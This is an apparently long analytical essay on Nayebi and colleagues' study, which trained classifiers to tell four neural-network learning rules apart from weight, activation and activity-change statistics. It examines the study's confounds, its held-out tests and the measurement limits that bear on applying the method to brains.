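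The four rules are SGDM, Adam, feedback alignment (FA) and information alignment (IA). Nayebi and colleagues left out pure Hebbian learning because its weights grow uncontrollably, which keeps it from training networks this deep. They also left out perturbation methods, which try random changes to weights or units and keep those that help, because these methods converge far too slowly. They say FA and IA incorporate aspects of the omitted rules. But IA is a weak substitute for Hebbian learning, because it applies its Hebbian term only to the backward weights. The experiment measured the forward weights, which learn from errors in all 1,056 networks.

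One conference reviewer of the study by Nayebi and colleagues expected many researchers to want a test of Hebbian against gradient-based rules. Another would have preferred a method that distinguishes supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, reasoning that no brain is likely to use any of the study's four rules exactly. That reviewer added that "we don't have much reason to believe" that the four rules are representative. All four reviewers still supported publication, according to the summary of the reviews.

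### From a network to 504 numbers

Nayebi and colleagues measured three observables in every layer, each chosen because neuroscientists can measure something like it.

The weights stand for the strengths of synapses, and the activations for the firing rates of the neurons that receive a signal. The third observable, the layer-wise activity change, is how much a layer's outputs change when its inputs change slightly. It stands for the effect an experimenter records in one neuron after stimulating another neuron connected to it.

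The activity change is a derivative, but it has nothing to do with the loss, so it exists for every learning rule, including rules that use no gradient of an error. Computing it separately for every output unit would have cost too much. Nayebi and colleagues therefore computed the total over all the output units of a layer and kept only averages. In a layer without a nonlinearity, where the outputs are $z = Wx$, the derivative of that total with respect to input $i$ is

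$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_j z_j = \sum_j W_{ji}$$

which is just the sum of the weights leaving input $i$. The activity change is therefore close to being a summary of the weights, although in a real layer it also depends on which units are active.

They used each observable in three forms: unchanged, as absolute values and as squares. For each form of the weights and the activations, they computed seven statistics: norm (the square root of the sum of squares), mean, variance, skew, kurtosis (how heavy the tails are), median and third quartile. For each form of the activity change, they computed only the mean. This gives $2 \times 3 \times 7 + 3 = 45$ statistics per layer.

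Nayebi and colleagues then removed every statistic that diverged at any point in the training of any network, which left 24. According to the labels in their slides, 13 of these describe the weights, 8 the activations and 3 the activity changes. The removed statistics include all the measures of skew and kurtosis and everything computed from squared activations.

The statistics that diverged had to be cut because a classifier can't use an infinite value, but cutting them probably discarded some evidence, since a statistic that diverges under one rule and stays finite under another helps tell the two apart. The cut also makes the set of features depend on which networks are in the collection. The version that Nayebi and colleagues' reviewers read had no CIFAR-10 or speech networks, and one reviewer worked out that it used 26 statistics. Two more presumably diverged when the new networks were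 added.

None of the 24 statistics closely matches the quantities that distinguish learning rules in theory. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's calculation, gradient descent and FA differ in how strongly the similarities between hidden activations align with the targets, but an average or a norm over a layer doesn't compare activations between examples. The Gaussian test of Pogodin and colleagues depends on the shape of the distribution of weight changes, and the nearest statistics to that, the skew and kurtosis of the weights, were dropped from the set.

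Each network trained for 100 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. Nayebi and colleagues saved it before training and then every five epochs, which makes 21 checkpoints. Each statistic has one value per checkpoint, so the 24 statistics give $24 \times 21 = 504$ values for each layer. They also gave the classifier the layer's position in the network, as the first, middle or last third.

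On ImageNet with batches of 256, consecutive checkpoints are about 24,000 weight updates apart. Any effect confined to a single step, such as Adam's first update changing each weight by exactly $\eta$, is far too brief to show up. The classifiers had to rely on the rule's cumulative effects over many thousands of steps.

Each example is one layer of one network. The 22 pairs of architecture and task have a total of 432 measured layers. With 12 settings and four rules, that gives 20,736 examples, or 5,184 for each rule. The classifier had to identify the rule from a single layer's 504 numbers and the layer's rough position.

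### The classifiers and their accuracy

Nayebi and colleagues compared three kinds of classifier.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) scores each learning rule with a weighted sum of the features, using fixed weights, and picks the rule with the highest score. It can succeed only to the extent that such sums separate the rules.

A random forest is a set of decision trees, here between 20 and 1,000. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the median weight at epoch 50 is above some threshold. Each is trained on a different random sample of the training examples, and the forest combines their predictions.

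The third classifier is a small neural network. It slides short learned filters along the sequence of features and combines their outputs in a second layer, so in principle it can learn patterns that the SVM can't.

They trained each classifier on three quarters of the examples and tested it on the rest, repeating this for ten random splits. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the percentage of each rule's test layers that each classifier labelled correctly when given all three observables. The last column is the plain average of the other four, since every rule had the same number of test layers.

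| Classifier | Adam | SGDM | IA | FA | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 41.9 | 48.5 | 77.3 | 53.0 | 55.2 |
| Small convolutional network | 58.2 | 50.8 | 63.1 | 71.3 | 60.9 |
| Random forest | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

The random forest mislabelled only about 18 of the 5,184 layers in a typical test set. The other two classifiers did clearly better than chance but mislabelled around two layers in five. The SVM's good result for IA is partly an artefact, since it labelled 39% of all test layers as IA when only 25% came from IA networks. About half of those labels were correct.

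So a classifier can find traces of the learning rule in these statistics even without knowing the architecture or the loss. It is harder to judge what the forest's 99.7% implies about learning rules in general, because the random splits made the task easier than it sounds. Nayebi and colleagues report exactly 1,296 test layers per rule, a quarter of 5,184, which suggests that they split the data by layer rather than by network. A network with 20 layers would then have had about 15 in the training set and five in the test set.

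The training and test sets also overlap in a closer way. For a test layer such as the tenth layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with Adam, the collection contains 11 other versions, from networks that differ only in batch size and random seeds. About eight of these will be in the training set with the correct label. A forest can do very well by finding these similar layers, which requires the rules to differ within each architecture and task but not in the same way across all of them. The tests on held-out architectures remove both kinds of overlap, so they are a much better guide to what the forest learned. Overlap can't fully explain the separability, though, because the SVM also had these similar layers available and is poorly suited to exploiting them, yet it still scored more than twice chance.

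Another reason for the forest's lead may be that the same change in a statistic can be relatively large in one layer and small in another. If the norm of a layer's weights rises by 2, that is a 20% increase from 10 but only a 2% increase from 100. A linear score that uses the difference changes by the same amount in both cases. A decision tree can first check the norm before training, which mostly reflects the layer's size, and then apply different thresholds to large and small layers. The small convolutional network could in principle learn something similar, but in most comparisons it was only slightly better than the SVM.

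Each observable also works by itself. The forest did about equally well with the weights, the activations or the activity changes alone, while the SVM did best with either the weights or the activity changes and worst with the activations. The same was true when Nayebi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the six possible pairs of rules.

The activity changes served a linear classifier about as well as the weights did, though they supply only 63 of the 504 features, compared with 273 from the weights and 168 from the activations. This may be because the activity changes are close to sums of weights, as the formula above shows.

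For a neuroscientist the poor linear result for activations is a little unwelcome, because firing rates are much easier to record than synaptic strengths. It doesn't mean that the activations hold less information about the rule, given how well the forest did with them. It means that one has to combine them in a more complicated way to get the information out, and that usually takes more data. (The activations also turned out to withstand measurement noise best, which may matter more in practice.)

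### Which rules the classifiers mixed up

The forest made too few errors to reveal much about which rules resemble each other, so the two weaker classifiers are more informative. For each pair of rules, the next table gives the percentage of layers trained with one rule that a classifier attributed to the other, averaged over the two directions.

| Pair | Linear SVM | Small convolutional network |
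|---|---|---|
| Adam and SGDM | 19.8 | 23.7 |
| Adam and IA | 17.8 | 12.4 |
| SGDM and IA | 17.1 | 14.3 |
| IA and FA | 16.3 | 10.3 |
| SGDM and FA | 12.4 | 7.4 |
| Adam and FA | 6.3 | 10.3 |

Both classifiers confuse Adam and SGDM more than any other pair, by a wide margin for the convolutional network but a narrow one for the SVM. Nayebi and colleagues say this is because Adam and SGDM differ in how they set step sizes, whereas FA and IA change the direction of the update. They conclude that the classifiers detect differences in the update's direction more easily than differences in its size.

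Adam also changes the direction of the whole update, but the main idea seems right. The FA networks offer a further check because they also set their step sizes with Adam. If the method of setting step sizes left the stronger trace, the classifiers should have mixed up Adam and FA more than Adam and SGDM. But the SVM mixed up Adam and FA least of all the pairs, and the convolutional network mixed them up less than half as often as Adam and SGDM. However, FA networks also perform worse on hard tasks, which could make them easier to recognise for a reason unrelated to the direction of their steps.

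IA's forward updates come to resemble true gradient steps during training, so both classifiers confused IA with SGDM more often than they confused FA with SGDM.

A reviewer of the study by Nayebi and colleagues objected that Adam and SGDM differ only in their learning rates, and that recognising a learning rate is a different problem from recognising a learning rule. Whether this is right depends partly on how "learning rule" is defined. The definition used here includes how a procedure sets its step sizes, so telling Adam from SGDM counts. Someone who only wants to know how a brain sends errors back could merge the two into one class, which would raise the classifiers' scores.

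### Which statistics mattered

Nayebi and colleagues also asked which of the 24 statistics the forest relied on, using a measure called Gini importance. The Gini impurity of a group of examples is

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the fraction of the group that comes from rule $k$. It is zero if every example comes from the same rule and 0.75 if the four rules are equally common. Suppose that one test in a tree sends all the Adam and SGDM layers one way and all the IA and FA layers the other. Each of the two new groups has an impurity of 0.5, so the test has reduced the impurity by 0.25. The importance of a feature is the total reduction from all the tests that use it, with more weight for tests that more examples reach. Nayebi and colleagues then added up each statistic's importance over the 21 checkpoints.

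The median weight was the most important of all the statistics. Among the activation statistics, the norms were the most important. The mean absolute and mean squared activity changes were about equally important, and the layer's position in the network was the least important. Nayebi and colleagues take this as a sign that an experimenter might need only a few well-chosen statistics.

They also warn against reading too much into the ranking, because Gini importance tends to favour features with many possible values. A tree can split a continuous feature at many thresholds, so there are more chances that one of them reduces impurity by luck. That bias probably explains some of the low score for layer position, which is a yes or no for each third of the network, but it can't explain why one continuous statistic ranks above another.

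Duplication among the statistics is a more serious problem for that comparison. The list includes both the norm of the weights and the norm of their absolute values, which are the same number because squaring removes the sign. The median of the squared weights is nearly the square of the median of the absolute weights, so a tree can make the same tests with either. The same is true of the third quartiles of the absolute and squared weights. When two features are interchangeable, trees use sometimes one and sometimes the other, and each gets only part of the credit. The plain median has no duplicate, so its credit isn't split. The weight norm may therefore be about twice as important as it appears, and without combined figures for each pair, one can't be sure that the median would still rank higher. Permutation importance, which Nayebi and colleagues mention as a less biased alternative, shuffles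 one feature at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. It too would understate the importance of both features in a pair unless they were shuffled together.

The ranking is odd even if it is right, as two reviewers of Nayebi and colleagues' paper pointed out. One asked why different learning rules should produce different median weights. The other didn't see how norms could reveal the rule, since norms surely depend just as much on the architecture and on settings such as the learning rate. Nayebi and colleagues concede in the published paper that they took an empirical approach because no theory yet exists for deriving the best statistics.

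A small calculation shows how the median weight in a layer could differ between two learning rules. Suppose 900 of a layer's 1,000 weights have a gradient of 1 and the other 100 have a gradient of −9. Gradient descent lowers each of the 900 by $\eta$ and raises each of the 100 by $9\eta$, which leaves the average weight unchanged. Sign descent, the idealised form of Adam, lowers the 900 and raises the 100 by the same amount $\eta$, so the average falls by $0.8\eta$. If the steps are small and the gradients are unrelated to the current values of the weights, the median shifts by about as much as the average. Over many such steps, the median would move away from its starting point under sign descent but stay about the same under gradient descent.

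The median may also be easier to compare across architectures. Starting weights are usually distributed symmetrically around zero, so the median starts near zero in a layer of any size, while the norm grows with the number of weights. The mean also starts near zero regardless of layer size, but it had less importance in the forest, and this difference remains unexplained. A few very large weights may make the mean noisier. The released data allow only a partial check of this because they contain the statistics and not the weights.

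The slides of Nayebi and colleagues plot four statistics for ImageNet networks trained under each learning rule, and the curves look distinctive. These plots can easily mislead readers about how visible the differences are, because the researchers removed three of the four statistics before training the classifiers: the norm of the squared weights, and the mean and norm of the squared activations. Of the four, they kept only the mean of the squared weights.

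### Since 2020

Along with the study, Nayebi and colleagues released the statistics of all the networks, the code, a tutorial and the saved results of the classifiers trained on all the observables, so that others could test new classifiers without training a thousand networks of their own. In a later conference poster, they reported the same results and invited experimental neuroscientists to collaborate. The study then became half of a chapter in Nayebi's doctoral thesis, *A Goal-Driven Approach to Systems Neuroscience* (2022), where it follows a part on data from living animals.

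No one appears to have published an independent rerun of the experiment or an extension of the collection to newer networks. The collection therefore still dates from 2020 and includes no transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and no networks trained with AdamW or Muon. Adding those optimizers would also require new statistics. Muon is known to limit the largest singular value of each weight matrix, and none of the 24 statistics measures that value.

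## Testing on unseen architectures and tasks, and ruling out other explanations

Suppose Adam raised the median weight in ResNets and lowered it in AlexNets, while SGDM did the opposite. A classifier trained on both architectures could identify the learning rule every time by first identifying the architecture and then checking whether the median had risen or fallen. On any other architecture, it would do no better than chance. Randomly splitting the networks into training and test sets can't reveal this problem, because every architecture in the test set also appears in the training set.

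The study's published code confirms that the random splits were made layer by layer. The splitting function in *cross_validation.py* shuffles all the layers trained with each rule and sets some aside for testing, without keeping layers from the same network together.

The same file contains the procedure for choosing each classifier's settings, such as the number of trees in the forest. The procedure compares settings on five further splits of the training examples, again without grouping examples by network, so it favours settings that work well on familiar networks. If this affects the score in a harder test, it probably lowers it.

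### Holding out architectures, curricula and tasks

Nayebi and colleagues also ran three harder tests, in which they trained the classifier without any networks of one kind and then tested it on those networks. In the first, they trained the random forest on nine of the ten architectures and tested it on the tenth, taking each architecture in turn. They think of an architecture as an "animal", since an experimenter would want to use the classifier on an animal that contributed nothing to its training. The second test holds out each of six training curricula in the same way, where a curriculum is a batch size together with a random order of the data. The third holds out each of the four tasks.

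Accuracy held up on unseen architectures and unseen curricula. It fell most for SimCLR and for the shallow networks trained on CIFAR-10. The hypothetical case of Adam and the median therefore did not occur, at least not across the architectures in this collection. But some of the three tests are much more demanding than others.

The curriculum test is the easiest, and in one respect it is easier than a random split. Each layer has 11 near copies in networks that differ from its own only in batch size or random seeds. A random split leaves about eight of them in the training set. Holding out a curriculum leaves ten, because it removes only the near copy that shares both the batch size and the data order. One of those ten comes from a network that differs from the test network only in data order. The test's strength is that it moves whole networks into the test set. Accuracy held up there,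 so the forest can't have relied much on comparing a layer with others from the same network.

Holding out an architecture removes all 11 near copies from the training set, but leaves similar architectures in it. When ResNet-34 is the test case, the training set still contains ResNet-18 and the second versions of both. Another architecture differs from AlexNet only in a normalising step, and the four small CIFAR-10 networks are variants of one design. A reviewer of Nayebi and colleagues' paper complained that the architectures were "rather similar" and that all the networks had learned from the same dataset. The published version includes speech and CIFAR-10 networks, which resolves the second complaint but only partly resolves the first. Nayebi and colleagues told the reviewers that smaller experiments on recurrent image networks, whose layers feed back into themselves, led to the same conclusions,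 but all ten architectures in the published collection are feedforward. Nobody has reported how well the forest classifies ResNets when its training set contains none.

The task test is the hardest, and so are its results to interpret. The four small networks were trained only on CIFAR-10, so holding out that task also holds out an entire family of architectures. Their learning rate also stayed constant for all 100 epochs, while on the other tasks it rose over the first six epochs and then fell by 90% at epochs 30, 60 and 80. The lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from the task, the architecture or the schedule. The loss is the least likely explanation, because CIFAR-10 networks learn to name categories, as the ImageNet and speech networks do.

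SimCLR is the only task with a substantially different kind of loss, so it is the only real test of whether the classifier works on an unfamiliar one. Its architectures, photographs and schedule were all used for ImageNet too, but the strength of the weight penalty changed along with the loss. Nayebi and colleagues added this penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to each loss to keep the weights small. For ResNets, they set its strength to 0.0001 on ImageNet and 0.000001 on SimCLR.

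That difference is large enough to affect the statistics directly. Under SGDM, a ResNet's full learning rate is 0.125, and momentum multiplies the effect of a constant gradient by ten. The ImageNet penalty therefore shrinks a weight by $0.125 \times 10 \times 0.0001 = 0.000125$ of its size at each step. An epoch has about 4,760 steps at a batch size of 256, so the penalty alone would shrink the weight by about 45% per epoch, compared with about 0.6% on SimCLR. The other gradients counteract this shrinkage, but a classifier that had learned how SGDM affects weight size under the strong penalty could easily misclassify networks trained under the weak one. The penalty may contribute as much as the loss to the drop in accuracy on SimCLR.

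The evidence that the method works regardless of the loss is weaker than the evidence that it works regardless of the architecture. In their abstract, Nayebi and colleagues claim generalisation to unseen architectures and curricula but not to unseen tasks, which seems right. In a later article for the Stanford AI Lab, they conclude that one can identify learning rules "without knowledge of the architecture or loss target". The classifier indeed isn't told which loss trained a given layer, but this doesn't show that it can handle a loss absent from its training data, which is the ability that would matter for a brain area whose loss nobody knows.

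### Settings that went along with the rule

Holding out networks guards against memorisation. It does nothing about a difference that accompanies the rule in every network, since that difference will be there in the test set as well. The base learning rate is an obvious candidate. Nayebi and colleagues used whatever rate worked best for each architecture and task, with these results at a batch size of 256:

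| Networks | SGDM and IA | Adam and FA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| AlexNets | 0.0125 | 0.001 |
| Small CIFAR-10 networks | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The gap between Adam's and SGDM's learning rates is a smaller flaw than it looks. Adam rescales each gradient first, so a rate of 0.001 means something different under Adam than under SGDM, and giving both rules the same rate would have made one of them train badly. SGDM's rate also varies more than tenfold between architectures, so the forest can't have succeeded by detecting a single step size.

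The tests lack variation within each rule. A reviewer of Nayebi and colleagues' paper asked what would happen if someone raised or lowered the learning rate and the penalty on the weights, and whether a classifier trained on one group of settings would work on another. Nayebi and colleagues answered that their networks already varied widely in both, but most of that variation was between architectures or tasks. For a given architecture and task, a rule's learning rate changed only in proportion to the batch size. The classifier therefore never had to recognise SGDM at a learning rate an engineer would consider poor, and there is no particular reason to expect a brain to use a rate an engineer would choose.

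The weight penalty is another confound, but only on CIFAR-10. Its strength there was $10^{-5}$ for three of the rules and $10^{-12}$ for IA, which becomes unstable if this setting is wrong. The CIFAR-10 networks trained with IA therefore had effectively no penalty, and a classifier might identify them partly by that difference.

Learning rates and penalties mainly affect how large the weights become, so it matters how much the classifiers depended on size. A reviewer had asked for a test of this, arguing that the absolute scale of weights or activations in an artificial network won't help anyone identify the rule in a brain. Nayebi and colleagues averaged each statistic over the whole of training, which reduced 504 numbers per layer to 24, and trained the classifiers again. Both the SVM and the forest did worse with every observable, but the forest's accuracy fell far less with the weights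 than with the other two. They conclude that scale contributes to the result but isn't sufficient in all cases. For the forest and the weights, that seems to slightly understate the role of scale. Averaging removed the shape of the trajectory but evidently kept most of the information the forest used, and a learning rate or a penalty can shift the average level of a weight statistic.

### The better-matched pairs

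The learning rates also cast doubt on the conclusion that the direction of an update leaves a clearer trace than its size. Nayebi and colleagues based that conclusion on the weaker classifiers mixing up Adam and SGDM more often than IA and FA. But IA ran at SGDM's learning rates and FA ran on Adam, so IA and FA networks differ both in how errors travel back and in how the step size is set. They should therefore be easier to tell apart than Adam and SGDM networks, which differ only in how the step size is set, whichever difference matters more.

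A fairer comparison uses pairs of rules that differ in only one way. SGDM and IA share their learning rates but send errors back differently. The same is true of Adam and FA. The published confusion matrices let us estimate how well a classifier separates any two rules. For each rule in a pair, we take the layers trained with it that the classifier assigned to either rule, and find the percentage it got right. The table gives the average of the two percentages, which would be 50% for guessing.

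| Pair | Main difference | Linear SVM | Small convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and SGDM | step size | 69.5 | 69.6 |
| SGDM and IA | error route | 77.7 | 79.8 |
| Adam and FA | error route | 88.2 | 86.7 |
| IA and FA | both | 79.5 | 86.6 |

The random forest separated all four pairs almost perfectly, so its results can't show which differences are easier to detect. For the other two classifiers, the pairs that differ in their error route are easier to tell apart than the pair that differs in its step size. The original conclusion therefore still holds, but the support comes from the second and third rows rather than from the comparison that Nayebi and colleagues made. The conclusion is also weaker than it was, because the gap between the first two rows is only eight to ten points, and the much larger gap between the first and third rows involves FA, whose networks perform worse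 than the rest.

Oddly, the last row shows that IA and FA, which differ in both respects, are no easier to separate than Adam and FA. This may be partly because the SVM labelled too many layers as IA, including a quarter of those from FA networks.

SGDM and IA are the most informative pair because IA's updates come to resemble those of backpropagation during training, which should make the two hard to distinguish. Both weak classifiers still classified nearly four in five layers correctly. Except for the CIFAR-10 networks, whose penalties differed, this is decent evidence that the way errors travel back through a network leaves its own trace.

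### Accuracy as a rival explanation

The reviewer who asked about learning rates also suspected that the classifiers were really detecting how well each network had learned its task. Statistics such as the norm or the median of the weights might be related to performance, and if some rules produce better networks than others, a classifier could use that relationship to identify the rule. In that case, the reviewer argued, researchers wouldn't need to measure any weights or activations. They could train networks with each rule and compare the networks' pattern of decisions with an animal's behaviour.

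FA gives some grounds for the suspicion. In the version of the paper that the reviewers read, Nayebi and colleagues reported that a linear classifier could separate FA from every other rule using activations alone, but could not always separate the better-performing rules from one another that way. One would expect this result if the activations mostly reflected how well the network performed, but also if random feedback had a large effect on activity.

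Nayebi and colleagues gave two replies. The first was that the rules other than FA overlap heavily in performance, and that architecture affects performance far more than the rule does. An AlexNet trained with its best rule does much worse than a ResNet-34 trained with its worst, so accuracy alone would be a poor guide to the rule across the whole collection. This is a good argument that a simple classifier isn't relying on accuracy, but it is less convincing for the random forest, which can apply different thresholds to different kinds of network. A small difference in accuracy within each architecture might be enough for it to identify the rule.

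As a second reply, Nayebi and colleagues trained classifiers to separate SGDM from IA using only ResNets trained on ImageNet, where the two rules reach similar accuracy. This gave them 96 networks, from four architectures, 12 settings and two rules. Classifiers using any one of the observables separated the rules easily. This is the best-controlled comparison in the study, because the two groups also have the same learning rates, task and architectures. If the classifiers could detect only accuracy, they should have done badly here.

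After reading the replies, the reviewer still asked for a test on networks with exactly the same accuracy, for instance by taking each network when it misclassifies 30% of the photographs. Networks with "similar" accuracy can still differ slightly. In Kunin and colleagues' results for ResNet-18, IA was about two points less accurate than backpropagation, and a gap like that could in principle help identify the learning rule if it recurred in every ResNet. It seems unlikely to explain why the rules are easy to separate with every observable, but the control doesn't rule it out.

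A more important limitation is that this experiment used random splits, so layers of one network, or near copies, could again appear in both the training and test sets. The architecture and task tests removed the near copies but included all four rules, with their different accuracies and learning rates. Each test therefore left open the explanation that the other was designed to exclude. Training the classifier on SGDM and IA in three of the ResNets and testing it on the fourth would rule out both explanations, and the released data should be sufficient for this.

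(Performance wouldn't replace these measurements in neuroscience anyway. Nayebi and colleagues point out that an animal's behaviour is often harder to measure than its neural activity, and that a brain area may be learning something, as SimCLR networks do, for which there is no score.)

### Missing rules and missing labels

These results don't apply to rules outside the collection, such as purely Hebbian rules, which the study left out because they can't train networks this deep. That failure is a reason to doubt that brains rely on Hebbian learning alone. But a brain may well use Hebbian changes somewhere, and a classifier given a recording of them would still label them as one of the four error-driven rules.

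Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*. The classifier was trained on networks labeled with their true learning rule, but for a brain, that rule is what we are trying to find. Their approach needs no such labels because they derive from each candidate rule a prediction of how activity should change.

The method is not circular, because the classifier learns from artificial networks, whose labels are correct, and can then be applied to a brain without a label. But someone who runs it on recordings from a monkey and gets the answer "IA" can't check how often such answers are right, because there is no monkey whose learning rule is known. They would have to assume that what holds for ten image-network architectures also holds for a cortex. The closest thing to evidence for that assumption is the held-out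 tests, in which even an unfamiliar task reduced accuracy.

Another of Nayebi and colleagues' reviewers suggested using a clustering algorithm, which sorts examples into groups by similarity without using labels. This might have helped. If the networks fell into four groups that matched the four rules, this would show that the rule is among the main things that make networks differ. More likely, they would group by architecture first, and the rule would be a subtler difference that one needs labels to find.

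### A stricter protocol

No published test appears to deal with all of these problems together. What follows is only reasoning about what such a test would have to include.

The first check takes very little work, because the statistics that Nayebi and colleagues released include a checkpoint from before training starts. The rule has not yet changed any weights at that point, so a classifier that sees only this checkpoint should score at chance, 25%. A higher score would mean that the networks differed from the outset. This is plausible, because the FA and IA networks have separate backward weights and came from different code, which might also have set up the forward weights differently.

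The same data could be split by whole network, so that all of a network's layers fall in either the training set or the test set. If the forest still scored close to 99%, the mixing of layers in the original splits was harmless, as the curriculum results already suggest. A harder test would hold out every network with a given combination of architecture and task, such as ResNet-18 on speech, while leaving ResNet-18 on photographs and ResNet-34 on speech in the training set. A large drop in accuracy on this test would mean that the forest had mostly been matching layers to their near copies. Holding out all the ResNets would be harder still. A classifier that failed only this last test could still be useful, but only to someone with good artificial models of the circuit they were recording from.

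Separating the rule from its settings requires training new networks. The study includes three error routes (true gradients, FA and IA) and two ways of setting the step size, but only four of the six possible combinations. A new experiment could add FA with momentum and IA with Adam, and run all six over a wide range of learning rates and penalties. A classifier could then be trained to identify the error route in networks that used momentum and tested on networks that used Adam. Success would show that the error route affects the statistics in a way that doesn't depend on how the network takes its steps. If the classifier failed, the labels "FA" and "IA" in the original results would have to refer to the whole training setup, including the learning rate. Some combinations may train too poorly to be worth comparing.

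Stopping every network when its error rate falls to 30% would match accuracy, but fast learners would have had fewer updates than slow ones, and the classifier might simply detect the length of training. It would be better to match the whole curve of accuracy over time, and also to train a classifier on that curve alone. If the curve identified the rule as well as the 24 statistics do, the statistics would add nothing wherever one can measure performance. If the statistics could still distinguish the rules when the curves were the same, differences in performance could not explain the result. If they could not, the result would be harder to interpret, because slowing SGDM to match FA's performance might also remove real differences between the two.

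The study's starting weights came from two random seeds, but an animal's come from evolution and earlier experience, and by the time of an experiment it already recognises objects. Two of the reviewers raised versions of this point. Nayebi and colleagues replied that their classifiers gave largely consistent results when they saw only late checkpoints, when the weights are already good. But the rule that the classifier had to identify had itself produced those good weights. A proper test would begin with weights that a different rule had trained on a different task, and would also vary the size and shape of the random starting distributions. A classifier that passed would be detecting how the rule changes weights, while one that failed might only be detecting how far the weights had moved from a familiar starting point, such as how far the median had drifted from zero. Such a classifier would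 still work in an experiment that measured the synapses beforehand, but not on a single recording from an adult animal.

The last step is to test the classifier on a rule that was missing from its training, and to allow it to answer "none of these". Part of this can be done with the released data, by leaving out each of the four rules in turn. Stronger versions would use a stabilised Hebbian rule, in networks small enough for that rule to train. The share of a forest's trees that agree is a measure of its confidence, so the test is whether that share falls when the rule is unfamiliar. If a forest trained without FA confidently labelled FA networks "IA", then a confident "IA" for a brain would be weak evidence, however well the forest had done on everything else. If its confidence did fall, the forest could begin to reject the whole list of rules, which a comparison between listed rules cannot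 do. Passing with one missing rule wouldn't guarantee passing with another, so the result would be stronger evidence if the missing rules were very different from those in the training set.

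## How much of the network and of its training must be measured

All the results so far come from reading every weight and activation in a layer, without error, at 21 points in training. An experimenter studying a brain can measure only a small share of a circuit's neurons or synapses, with noise, and only on certain days. Nayebi and colleagues imitated these limits in their artificial networks. Based on the results, they suggest, as a hypothesis, recording the electrical activity of several hundred neurons many times during learning, with wide gaps between recordings. A reviewer of their paper called the step from these networks to a real brain "a stretch".

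### How often to measure

To imitate occasional recording sessions, the researchers gave the random forest only a few checkpoints from each network, spaced 5, 15 or 25 epochs apart. The forest identified the learning rule better from widely spaced checkpoints than from the same number close together, whichever observable it used. According to the Stanford AI Lab article, the weights were the most reliable observable when there were few checkpoints, though the activations worked about as well when there were enough checkpoints.

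Widely spaced checkpoints may have helped because they cover more of training, rather than because of the spacing itself. Four checkpoints cover 15 of the 100 epochs if they are 5 epochs apart, and 75 if they are 25 apart. Except on CIFAR-10, four widely spaced checkpoints always span at least two of the learning rate's drops at epochs 30, 60 and 80, while four close ones span at most one. The forest may therefore have benefited from data on how a network responds to an engineer's schedule, which has no known counterpart in a brain.

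Closely spaced checkpoints may have had another disadvantage. The checkpoints came from random places in each trajectory, and a set of four close ones can start at 18 different points in training, compared with six for a set of four wide ones. If each network had its own starting point, as the description suggests, the forest often had to classify the rule without information about how far training had gone. It is therefore safest for an experimenter to spread the recordings over the whole of learning. The gap between recordings can be applied to animals only as a fraction of training. Twenty-five epochs on ImageNet are about 30 million photographs, far more than an animal could view, but they are also a quarter of training, which is three to four days for a task that an animal learns in two weeks.

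Nayebi and colleagues also trained classifiers on the early, middle or late third of training and tested them on another third, because an experimenter rarely knows how far an animal's learning has gone. The test is harder than it sounds because the learning rate also changes between thirds. Equal thirds of the 21 checkpoints would be epochs 0–30, 35–65 and 70–100, which nearly match the stages of the learning rate schedule. A classifier trained on the first third would have data mostly from the full learning rate, and in the last third it would be tested on data from rates a hundred to a thousand times smaller. The researchers conclude that their results generalise to cases where only part of the training trajectory can be observed.

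When the statistics were averaged over all of training, the linear classifier lost the most accuracy, and the random forest lost far less with weights than with activations. Activations seem to hold more of their evidence in how they change than weights do, so a laboratory that records activity needs repeated sessions. The forest's success with averaged weights probably depends on their absolute size. That makes the result less useful to a laboratory, because a microscope measures a synapse's brightness in arbitrary units, and nobody knows how to convert those into the weights of an artificial network.

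### How many units, and how much noise

For the other two limits, the researchers used only feedback alignment (FA) and information alignment (IA), in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with and without labels. The collection holds only 48 such networks. The researchers measured between 0.003% and 100% of the units and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 10. They then used the random forest to identify which of the two rules had trained each network, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

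They chose this pair because the two rules treat backward weights so differently. If noise made even these two indistinguishable, subtler differences would probably be undetectable too. But a recording good enough to separate FA from IA might still be too poor to separate SGDM from Adam, especially as the FA networks' step sizes were also set differently.

Activations were the most robust to both noise and small samples. With weights, noise could ruin identification even at sample sizes typical of synapse imaging (several hundred to several thousand synapses, according to the Stanford AI Lab article). This is the main evidence for the advice to record activity.

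Percentages make it hard to tell how many neurons must be measured, because layers differ so much in size. In a standard ResNet-18, a layer near the input has about 200,000 activations and 37,000 weights, while a layer near the output has about 25,000 activations and 2.4 million weights. Three hundred activations are 0.15% of the first layer and 1.2% of the second. For an average over units, the number sampled matters much more than the percentage, because the error from sampling $n$ independent units shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ however large the layer is, which makes "several hundred" plausible.

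But the networks are unusually easy to sample. The 25,000 activations near the output come from only 512 filters, each applied with the same weights at 49 positions in the image. A random sample of 500 activations, or 2%, would include activations from about 320 of the 512 filters. Neurons in the cortex don't share weights like this, so a 2% sample may represent them less well.

### The scale of the noise

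The noise levels are absolute, so a noise of 1 is much larger relative to a weight than to an activation. ResNets normalise the signals in each layer, so activations typically have a spread of around 1. Weights are much smaller. A common scheme draws the starting weights with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/m}$, where $m$ is the number of inputs a unit sums. In ResNet-18, $m$ is 576 in the early layer described above and 4,608 in the late one.

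Suppose an experimenter wants the average of some quantity whose spread across units is $\sigma$, and each measurement has noise $s$. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + s^2}{n}}$$

so noise multiplies the number of units needed for a given precision by $1 + s^2/\sigma^2$. With $s = 1$:

| Observable | Spread without noise | Increase in units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | about 1 | 2 times |
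| Weights, early layer | 0.059 | 289 times |
| Weights, late layer | 0.021 | 2,305 times |

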